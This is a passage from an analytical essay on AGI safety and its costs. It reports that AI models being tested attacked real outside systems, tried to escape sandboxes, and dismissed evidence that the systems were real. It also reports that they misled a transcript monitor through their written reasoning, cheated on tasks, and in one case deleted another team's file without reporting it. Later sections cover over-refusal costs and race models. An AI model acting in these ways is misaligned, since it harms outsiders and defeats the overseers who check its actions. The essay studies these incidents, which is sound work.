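The frequency of such behaviour is much harder to estimate. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and that the first three incidents involved six of them, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as bad, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Neither figure is a harm rate. The first stage of the wider search flagged only about 2% of the transcripts for closer review as possible cases of internet access, and a model that can't reach outsiders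 can't attack them. A useful rate would count only the runs in which a model could reach real systems and had some reason to attack them.

### Was it the test or the model?

Mistakes by the testers made all four of Anthropic's incidents possible. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). AISI allowed internet access deliberately, but Cyber Daily reports its explanation that a configuration error in the exercise had left the task without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive attempts.

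In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that everything around them was a simulation. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both its models and its security. In the September analysis, Anthropic faults the models for explaining away evidence that the systems were real and for pursuing their task recklessly. It also admits that it should not have relied on what a model wrote to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

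To separate the causes, Anthropic's researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence in front of them. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company, so they tried adding different kinds of information:

| What the researchers added | How often Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real and years old | 67% |
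| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The model had assumed it had permission, and a clear instruction was enough to stop it. Most of the 23% only read pages or data. Better instructions would probably have prevented this incident, though a careful person would have asked before breaking into a real company.

Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse, because stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI's researchers found much the same in their own replications. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real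 people. The paper also reports similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

The early Opus 4.6 case is the closest to a pure testing failure. The model accidentally made its task impossible and tried to stop, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the session going. It tried to stop seven more times, but it almost never considered whether the machines it was attacking might belong to someone outside the exercise.

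Anthropic believes that the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. That is probably true, and it means that one configuration error was enough to expose outsiders to whatever the model did next. Anthropic also found in tests that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three main incidents, as would monitors it built afterwards.

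An existing monitor that reviewed transcripts after the event did worse. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the activity as a harmless simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The network and the model's own restraint had already failed as barriers, and the model's bad reasoning then caused the monitor to fail too. Shared failures like this would undermine a safety case that multiplies the barriers' failure probabilities as if they were independent.

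### What do rates in chosen scenarios mean?

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents so that it could test several models many times. In one, the model had to solve a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. In another, it had an ordinary software task that it couldn't finish without breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment where it was supposed to work. The third was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. These are the shares of runs in which each model misbehaved:

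| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape from the sandbox | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape from the sandbox but did severe simulated harm in a third of the hacking runs. Sonnet 4.6 was much better than Mythos 5 on one test and worse on another. So a model's harm rate means little unless the situation is specified. Even the column of zeros needs careful interpretation, because a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

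Anthropic warns against reading the hacking figures, which come from 150 runs, as rates for ordinary use. An automated auditor was trying to make the models misbehave. The company also doesn't know how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear permission. To get the harm rate in use, we need to multiply that frequency by the hacking rate on such tasks, and the test measures only the hacking rate. Taken at face value, the 33% gives a harm rate of about one in 3 million if such a task comes up once in a million, and about one in 3,000 if it comes up once in a thousand.

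Another difficulty is that the models can detect that they are being tested. Whenever Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm, they had first written, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better if the people were real. But in July, Mythos 5 reasoned the same way about people who were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model has written that it is in one.

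Good behaviour in tests is open to the same doubt. AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tried, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models did better. The newer models' training may have improved, or they may have been more aware of being evaluated. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any number of trials and still be dangerous. More trials can't settle this unless the testers also make the test hard to tell from real use.

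The widest public comparison so far is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures the percentage of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

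Faisal reports that the scenarios are set in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. That is enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash in these scenarios, but not to measure a low cheating rate precisely. For example, the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. By the rule of three, even a model that never cheated in 125 runs (25 scenarios, five times each) could have a true rate of 2.4%.

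Cheating also differs from harming outsiders. Gray Swan counts as cheating tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Often this harms only the user, who gets bad work. But in one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), Cawley reports the view that small cheats are a warning about how a model will behave in more serious settings. Anthropic's experiment with a version of Opus 4.8 that it trained to cheat supports this view, but doesn't show how to calculate a harm rate from a cheating rate.

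Cheating can also make test results misleading. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, UK AISI reports finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a test may seem to have an ability it lacks. If a safety test has a similar flaw, a model may pass it without being safe.

Reports from ordinary use avoid the problem of artificial scenarios, but they can't show how often agents cause harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, mostly from their users. An AI classifier rated about 79% of them negligible or minor and 121, or 3.4%, severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and there is no count of the tasks that agents completed over the same period. The 121 severe cases would be about one in 800,000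 if agents had completed 100 million tasks, but about one in 80 million if they had completed 10 billion. The collection will also miss harm to outsiders who never learned that an AI was responsible.

Scenario tests are more useful for finding faults and checking whether a new version has them. Before 2026, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules. Its pre-release tests therefore gave no warning of what Mythos 5 would do. The company has since added such an exercise but expects its tests to have other gaps still.

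## What does safety cost?

Finding and fixing faults takes time and money. The second half of the perfect-safety assumption is that a developer can do both without delaying the product or making it more expensive or less useful.

Safety alone is easy, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* pointed out, because a developer can build nothing. What matters is how much people give up to have an AGI that is both safe and worth using. Researchers call this the alignment tax or safety tax, and it takes several forms:

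- money and computing, such as running a second program to check every answer;
- delay, while a developer tests a product or builds safeguards for it;
- lost capability, when safety training makes a system worse at its other work;
- over-refusal, when a system turns down a harmless request that resembles a harmful one;
- withheld uses, when a developer keeps an ability from most customers, including those who would use it well.

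Developers can often trade one cost of safety for another. For example, an agent that checks with its user before doing anything irreversible takes more of the user's time. Google DeepMind's paper suggests limiting how much a model explores during training, which makes the model less likely to find loopholes in its reward but also less likely to find creative solutions.

### When alignment cost almost nothing

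*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Amanda Askell and colleagues with the first study of the alignment tax, in 2021. They tried simple methods, such as starting each conversation with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. These methods worked better on larger models and did not make those models worse at other tasks.

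In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used people's judgements to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The people comparing answers preferred those from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable settings) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. InstructGPT lost some ability at reading comprehension and translation, but the team recovered most of this by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

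InstructGPT's alignment training gave customers a large benefit and required them to give up little. It helped outsiders less, because the model mainly learned to follow its user's instructions. When users asked for abusive text, InstructGPT wrote more abusive text than GPT-3 did.

### What safety training did to reasoning models

Newer models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training such a model first to reason and then to refuse harmful requests. They measured its accuracy on three sets of maths and science problems and counted how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

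The study mainly used s1.1-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters. It also used two sets of 1,000 safety examples each. The SafeChain examples contain long chains of reasoning, while the DirectRefusal examples contain a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal.

| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
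| After SafeChain as well | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal instead | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips and almost eliminated the model's harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before it had learned to reason. A developer who looked only at the computing bill would have missed that loss.

A larger loss in performance did not always bring more safety. With SafeChain, a model based on DeepSeek's work lost about one percentage point on the science problems, or two questions out of 198, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another model, LIMO32B, lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

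Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when a developer trains in this order. That is probably too strong, because they used only safety examples in the second stage, whereas Ouyang's team had reduced the loss by mixing in other material. DirectRefusal may also have taught the model to think less about everything. SafeChain's creators had found that it improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues did not.

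*SAVeR²* (2026) gives a definition that leaves the question open. If *J*(θ₀) is a model's reasoning score before safety training and *J*(θ) is its score afterwards, the change is

Δ = *J*(θ) − *J*(θ₀).

A safety tax exists only if Δ is negative, and its size is the drop in the score. By contrast, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows safety training, so its definition excludes safety training that causes no loss. More usefully, the survey describes a comparison of remedies. Merging models worked best, for instance by averaging a model's settings from before and after alignment, but some loss remained even with the better remedies.

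Researchers have since tried freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning, and choosing safety examples of moderate difficulty. These methods may nearly eliminate the loss of performance on a particular test. To show that safety training had not weakened any of a model's abilities, a developer would have to test everything the model could do, which for an AGI is nearly all intellectual work.

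### Paying to check every answer

A developer can also leave the model as it is and add a filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes smaller models that Anthropic trained to read questions and answers and block any that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. With the filter, the model refused more than 95% of attempts to trick it, compared with 14% without. The filtered model took 23.7% more computing to run and refused an extra 0.38% of real users' requests.

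Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both the extra compute and the wrongful refusals in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first made the filter stronger by having it read each answer together with its question, which increased its compute by about half. Then they split the work between two filters. Suppose the first filter uses 1 unit of compute per conversation and the second, more accurate one uses 3. If the first passes only the most suspicious 10% of conversations to the second, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units instead of 3. The first filter can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone, because it only sends conversations on for a second check.

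The first stage of the final version needs even less computation because it reuses numbers that the main model computes while writing its answer. Altogether, the changes cut the stronger filter's computation by a factor of 40. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the filter now adds about 1% to the computing bill and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. On a service with a billion requests a day, that would reduce wrongful refusals from 3.8 million to 500,000. The new filter was also harder to break, with one serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts.

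These are the best available measurements of the alignment tax, because they come from real traffic. But they cover only one kind of misuse, and the running costs don't include research. For the first filter alone, Anthropic recruited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered prizes of up to $15,000.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show who gets refused. Most people never ask about toxins, so a rate of 0.05% hardly affects them, but a toxicologist might be refused several times a day.

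### One model, two releases

By mid-2026 the models had become much more capable, and Anthropic accepted far more wrongful refusals than before. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

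Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the filters also block requests that are probably harmless. The company made this margin much larger than in any earlier release. It also moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch, doubling the number of people working on the problem.

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding work more often. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same software flaws. If so, customers lost time and faced extra refusals for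 a fix that did little to protect outsiders.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to Opus 5, a less capable model, because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. In August, a better filter reduced these diversions by about 85%, so people could get help from Fable 5 with things like lab results. Because almost all biology questions had been diverted, an 85% reduction can still leave many diversions, and Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

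The November releases follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model at the same price. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations with legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2.

For most other work, the safeguards seem to reduce performance very little. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. In cybersecurity and protein design, the page gives scores only for Mythos, so they don't show how much performance an ordinary customer loses. Fable 5.2's users also give up some privacy, because they have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

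Withholding a use can leave outsiders less safe. Suppose a small hospital's only technician wants to find the flaws in its software before criminals do. If the technician doesn't know about the application scheme, or the hospital doesn't qualify, its patients lose some protection. Working out the full loss from withheld uses would require an estimate of the value of all the defences and medicines that people would otherwise have developed, which benchmark scores can't provide.

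### Can a safe and trusted system be an AGI?

The measurements leave open whether some loss of ability is unavoidable. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. They use strict definitions:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
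- People trust a system if they assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

The proof resembles Turing's. In its simplest form, a system *A* reads programs and says whether they always halt:

1. Someone writes a program *G* that asks *A* about *G* itself. If *A* answers "halts", *G* runs for ever. If *A* gives any other answer, *G* halts at once.
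2. If *A* answered "halts", the answer would be false. A safe system makes no false claims, so *A* doesn't give that answer.
3. *G* therefore halts.
4. People who trust *A* can use its safety as a premise and prove that *G* halts. *A* can never say so, which means they can solve a problem that *A* can't.

Retraining *A* to recognise *G* doesn't help, because someone can write a new program about the retrained system. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for a system that checks whether programs ever enter a harmful state. They also loosen the first definition to let a system state probabilities that are within 0.25 of the truth. Even then, the system always abstains on some program that provably halts at least 99% of the time.

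The mathematics is sound, but the definitions are far from the ordinary meanings of these words. A system that never makes a false claim counts as safe, though like Russell's formal oracle it can still help a bomb-maker. A harmless mistake about a museum's closing time can make a system count as unsafe. A later version of the paper replaces "safe" with "accurate", which better describes what the theorem covers.

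Trust is also stronger here than in everyday life. People who trust a lift expect it to hold, but people who trust *A* use its safety as a premise in proofs. If they only thought *A* was very reliable, step 4 would give them good reason to expect that *G* halts, but no proof.

The definition of AGI is the most demanding of the three, since a system fails it by missing a single problem. People would fail a similar test. An example is the sentence "Harriet will never say that this sentence is true." If Harriet never says anything false, she can't say that the sentence is true, because saying so would make it false. The sentence is therefore true, and friends who trust her can say so, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

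Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that looser definitions may be good enough in practice. They also speculate that programs that consult the system about themselves may not be far-fetched once AI is general-purpose. They may be right, since an AGI would probably review software that calls on the same AGI. But such software would rarely wait for the verdict and then do the opposite. The theorem shows that a perfectly accurate system must give up some ability, but the loss could be as small as a few puzzles that no customer would ask about.

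### Does safety pay for itself?

There is a good case that "tax" is the wrong word for much of this. Stopping a coding agent from deleting another team's files makes it a better product. Customers have reason to pay for reliability, because a company can't hand its accounts to an agent that cheats on half its tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests and is also among the most capable models on sale. Human judges preferred InstructGPT, which was also better aligned with its users.

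The classifiers' computing overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1% in roughly a year, and Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per word than Fable 5.1. Sometimes the safer choice takes fewer resources from the start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching a system's intelligence to its task, since most tasks don't need the most intelligent model and a less capable one wastes less.

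This case is strongest where the customer and the outsider want the same thing. Both benefit if an agent never runs commands on the wrong server. But a filter that blocks a customer's virology question protects outsiders, while the customer gets only a worse answer. In Gans's model, some users will pay extra for the unrestricted version, and wanting reliability would not make them give it up.

Progress in reducing the drawbacks of safeguards is also less reassuring when the danger keeps growing. Anthropic had reduced wrongful refusals to 0.05% with one filter on one model, but within months it was blocking almost all biology questions on a more capable model. Research seems to reduce the drawbacks of a given level of protection, but each new ability can require protection that nobody yet knows how to provide without serious drawbacks. An AGI's maker also cannot avoid much of this problem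 by limiting the system to a narrow task, because people want an AGI for its generality.

### The costs that no one has measured for an AGI

Developers have measured how much extra computing and how many extra refusals some filters cause, and both are falling, at least for a fixed kind of danger. They have also measured how much reasoning ability models lose through safety training, mostly in models much smaller than the leading ones, and newer training methods reduce that loss. None of these measurements is for an AGI, and the largest burdens of making one safe may be human checking and delay.

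Suppose an AGI does a 40-hour job in one hour, and a person needs four hours to check the result. With the check, the job takes five hours, which is five times as long as without it but still eight times faster than a person working alone. A product can therefore be well worth buying even if safety checks make it much slower, although a rival who skips the check will be faster.

The cost of delay could be far larger. Google DeepMind's paper cites an estimate by Russell that raising everyone's living standards to a level considered respectable in a rich country would be worth about $13,500 trillion today, if people value next year's income 5% less than this year's. If AGI could deliver all of this at once, waiting a year would cost about $640 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output.

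The same arithmetic can justify waiting. Suppose AGI built now has a 90% chance of success, and a failed AGI would deliver none of the benefit. A year of safety work is then worth the delay if it raises the chance of success by more than 4.5 percentage points. The threshold is lower if failure would also destroy what people already have. No one has measured how much a year of work would raise the chance of success.

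## Which conclusions survive if safety is partial or costly?

Some conclusions about AGI hold only if a product can be made harmless at no extra cost, and others hold either way. Gans's negative result is a good one to start with, because his only reason for assuming that safe products were possible was to give the funders their best chance.

### Gans's result gets stronger

Gans concluded that well-meaning funders can't keep unrestricted AGI out of use. Their position is probably worse if safe AGI is expensive. The reasoning below is an inference from Gans's set-up, not one of his results.

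In the earlier example of 100 users, 60 would pay 10 for either version, and 40 would pay 10 for the safe version and 20 for the unrestricted one. If safety is free, a for-profit firm with no competitors sells both versions and earns 600 + 800 = 1,400, compared with 1,000 from selling the unrestricted version to everyone at 10. If each safe copy costs 8 to run, selling both versions earns only 120 + 800 = 920, so the firm drops the safe one and sells the unrestricted version to everyone. The number of people using unrestricted AGI then rises from 40 to 100. The most that the funders' organisation can earn falls from 1,000 to 200, which is unlikely to cover the cost of developing AGI.

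If the safe version also does some harm, the funders need a goal other than minimising the use of unrestricted AGI. Suppose each user of the unrestricted version causes 10 units of harm and each user of the safe version causes 1. If a firm selling both versions to these users would cause 460 units and the organisation alone would cause 100, keeping the firm out would still prevent 360 units of harm. But a low price may attract people who would otherwise have used no AGI, and if 360 of them sign up, the organisation will cause 460 units too. If no rival is close to AGI, the funders would protect outsiders best by building nothing.

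### A race in which safety costs speed

In other models developers choose how safe to be, and the more careful ones risk losing a race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

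A team values its own success at 1, any disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, but it can't be as careful as it likes. Let Δ be its lead in capability over the runner-up. To overtake it, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can raise its safety until these two values are equal, which happens at

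*s* = Δ/*e*,

or it can choose total safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then also be just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 from losing. With an enmity of 0.2, the same lead allows total safety.

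Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all possible capabilities. For *e* = 1 and μ = 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Only their own | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more for winning than skimping on safety. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

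In this race, a team at *s* = 1 never causes a disaster, but that safety isn't free. If no team could get above 0.9, the chance of disaster in the two-team race where everyone knows everyone's capability would rise only from 52% to 53%, because competition usually keeps the winner well below 0.9 anyway. The limit would matter more when competition is weak, because teams that would have chosen total safety would instead have a 10% chance of disaster that no amount of cooperation could remove.

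The same limit affects a proposed remedy. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every firm to give a share τ of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then matters less, which has the same effect on the race as reducing the enmity to

*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*),

where *d* is how bad the firms think it is for the money to go to those causes, on a scale where a disaster is 1. If the firms in the earlier example pledge half their profits and *d* is 0.2, the enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. The leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.72, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%.

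Bova and colleagues find that firms which sign the pledge before any of them has a clear lead can, in theory, guarantee full safety and all expect to be better off. If the best attainable safety level were 0.9, the pledge could still make firms more careful, but it couldn't guarantee safety. They also note that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

### A race in which safety competes for money

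In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, they spend more on speed overall, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

There is also a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, and above which they expect to lose but race anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win.

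In an invented example, a successful AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rival, and each firm loses 200 if doom occurs. If the chance of doom is 40%, the builder expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, and the other firm expects −80. Both would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave them at 0. But a firm that expects its rival to build AGI anyway would rather build it first (−20) than let the rival do so (−80).

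The rival could change this by being more careful. If it lowered its own chance of causing doom to 5%, losing to it would be worth −10, better than the −20 from winning recklessly. This helps explain why a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly may get its competitors to slow down too. UChicago Harris reports that a government project designed to put safety before speed could have a similar effect.

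This is more hopeful than Gans's model, where a well-meaning developer can't make the for-profit firms behave better. The difference seems to be who suffers the harm. A firm's owners have a selfish reason to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them too, but they may not care about a river their product poisons in another country. So Gans's pessimism may apply better to ordinary external harm than to extinction.

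Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more money for each firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on doom risk reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms can afford more safety as well as more speed. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a small industry. These results concern whether the risk rises or falls, so they don't depend on any firm being able to eliminate it.

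In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe may not deter competitors from racing. In the invented example, the chance of doom is 40% whoever wins. The expected loss from doom is therefore the same for the winner and the loser, and winning is worth 60 more than losing whether the loss from doom is 200 or 2,000. Tan calls the conditions in which competitors deploy despite expecting a net loss the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes this region larger. If the loss from doom were only 100, the winner would expect to gain 20. At 200, the winner would expect a net loss, but the incentive to race would be just as strong.

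The risk of doom cancels out only if it is the same whoever wins. Suppose that hurrying gives the firm a 50% chance of causing doom, while its rival's chance stays at 40%. If the loss from doom is 200, winning is worth −50 and losing −80, so the firm still prefers to win. If the loss is 2,000, winning is worth −950 and losing −800, so the firm would rather lose. Tan proposes to discourage unsafe racing by holding developers liable for the damage or by making winners share the prize. Liability would have to deter developers in advance, since no court could collect damages after an extinction.

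### Safer products with more users

The race models look at the danger from whichever AGI arrives first. A safer product can also do more harm in total than a dangerous one, simply because more people use it. These figures are invented:

| | Less safe product | Safer product |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 200 million |
| Yearly rate of harm per user | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Harms a year | 100 | 200 |

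The second product is a hundred times safer per user, but it has two hundred times as many users, so it harms twice as many people. The totals would be equal if the second product had 100 million users. A regulator who limits the rate of harm per user would prefer the second product, while one who limits the total number of victims would prefer the first.

This doesn't show that making the product safer was a mistake. If 200 million people would have used the less safe version anyway, it would have caused 20,000 harms, and the safer design prevented 19,800 of them. Safety increases total harm only if it attracts the extra users, which can happen. Sterri and Skjelbred note in *Automation and Its Discontents* that alignment techniques such as training on human feedback have arguably been crucial to AI's commercial success, because they made it reliably useful. Even then, the extra users also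 benefit, so a product that harms more people may do more good overall. It could count as safe on the expected-effect reading, though the benefits to others do little for the extra 100 victims.

### The climb to Armageddon

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make a similar philosophical argument about how powerful AI becomes. They argue that safety work may be worse than useless if it never becomes perfect. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from eventually falling, so giving it to her could mean she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

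They apply this to AI with four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

On this argument, we shouldn't provide the safety measures, because they delay failure until AI is more powerful. For example, if AI's power doubles every year and safety work delays the first failure from year 3 to year 6, AI will be eight times as powerful when it fails as it would have been without that work. A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though the argument is meant to work with other definitions too. It doesn't apply to safety measures in general, since many don't make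 later failures worse. Locking your front door, for instance, doesn't make later burglars more dangerous.

The paper presents the argument partly as a puzzle, in which anyone who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise is false. It discusses three kinds of reply, labelled optimism, mitigation and holism.

### Can safety outrun the danger?

Optimists reject the premise that failure is certain. Their argument requires safety to improve faster than the danger grows, because if safety work only makes disasters rarer, a disaster comes later, when AI is more powerful.

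Cappelen and colleagues doubt that an AGI product can be built with no possibility of harm to outsiders. Safety measures depend on people, rules and physical switches, all of which sometimes fail. Getting closer to perfect safety also takes more and more precision, whereas causing damage takes none. People could use AI to improve safety, but even if its ability to protect and its ability to harm stayed equal on average, its ability to harm might be greater for a while, and that could be enough for a disaster.

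These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't show that every safety measure has to keep getting more precise as AI gets more powerful. The drug pump's dose limit, for example, doesn't depend on how clever the planner is. It is much harder to say whether people could find equally simple limits for everything an AGI might do.

### Can people soften the fall?

Mitigators accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation also depends on fallible people and equipment, and that nobody can bring back the dead. They compare undoing a disaster to cancelling a ripple in a pond, which is much harder than throwing the stone that caused it.

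They also argue that mitigation could make things worse by changing when failures happen. Suppose the damage from a failure equals the square of the year it happens in. A failure that is sure to happen in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If it is equally likely to happen in year 2 or year 8, the average date is still year 5, but the expected damage is (4 + 64)/2 = 34. Mitigation therefore has to avoid both delaying failures and spreading out their dates.

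This shows that mitigation could backfire, but not that it usually would. A net that prevented 90% of the damage would reduce the 34 units to 3.4. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures both prevent falls and soften them. For example, handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber get higher, and she could also grab them as she fell. They agree that climbing with handles "could be a great idea".

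### Does only the first failure matter?

Holists say the argument gives too much weight to the first failure. In a good example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we do, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but we should obviously still save the village, because the other attacks will happen anyway.

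They answer that AI is less predictable than the terrorist. A superintelligent AI might ignore people, so nobody can be completely sure that an Armageddon is coming. An early accident might also lead to precautions that prevent a later one, while a good safety record might attract more investment and bring the final disaster sooner. They agree that the overall effect is complicated. But the possibility that AI will ignore us also counts against their first premise. It doesn't strictly contradict that premise, because an AI that ignored people could still cause 10,000 deaths by accident, but it makes it harder to be certain of a failure.

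Another holist reply is that people learn from serious failures. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if using chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. That assumes the climbs don't affect one another, but they do if people learn from failures. Other holists think AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this too speculative, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. That is a fair reason not to count on the benefits, but their argument also relies on a forecast of AI's long-term effects.

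### Is failure certain?

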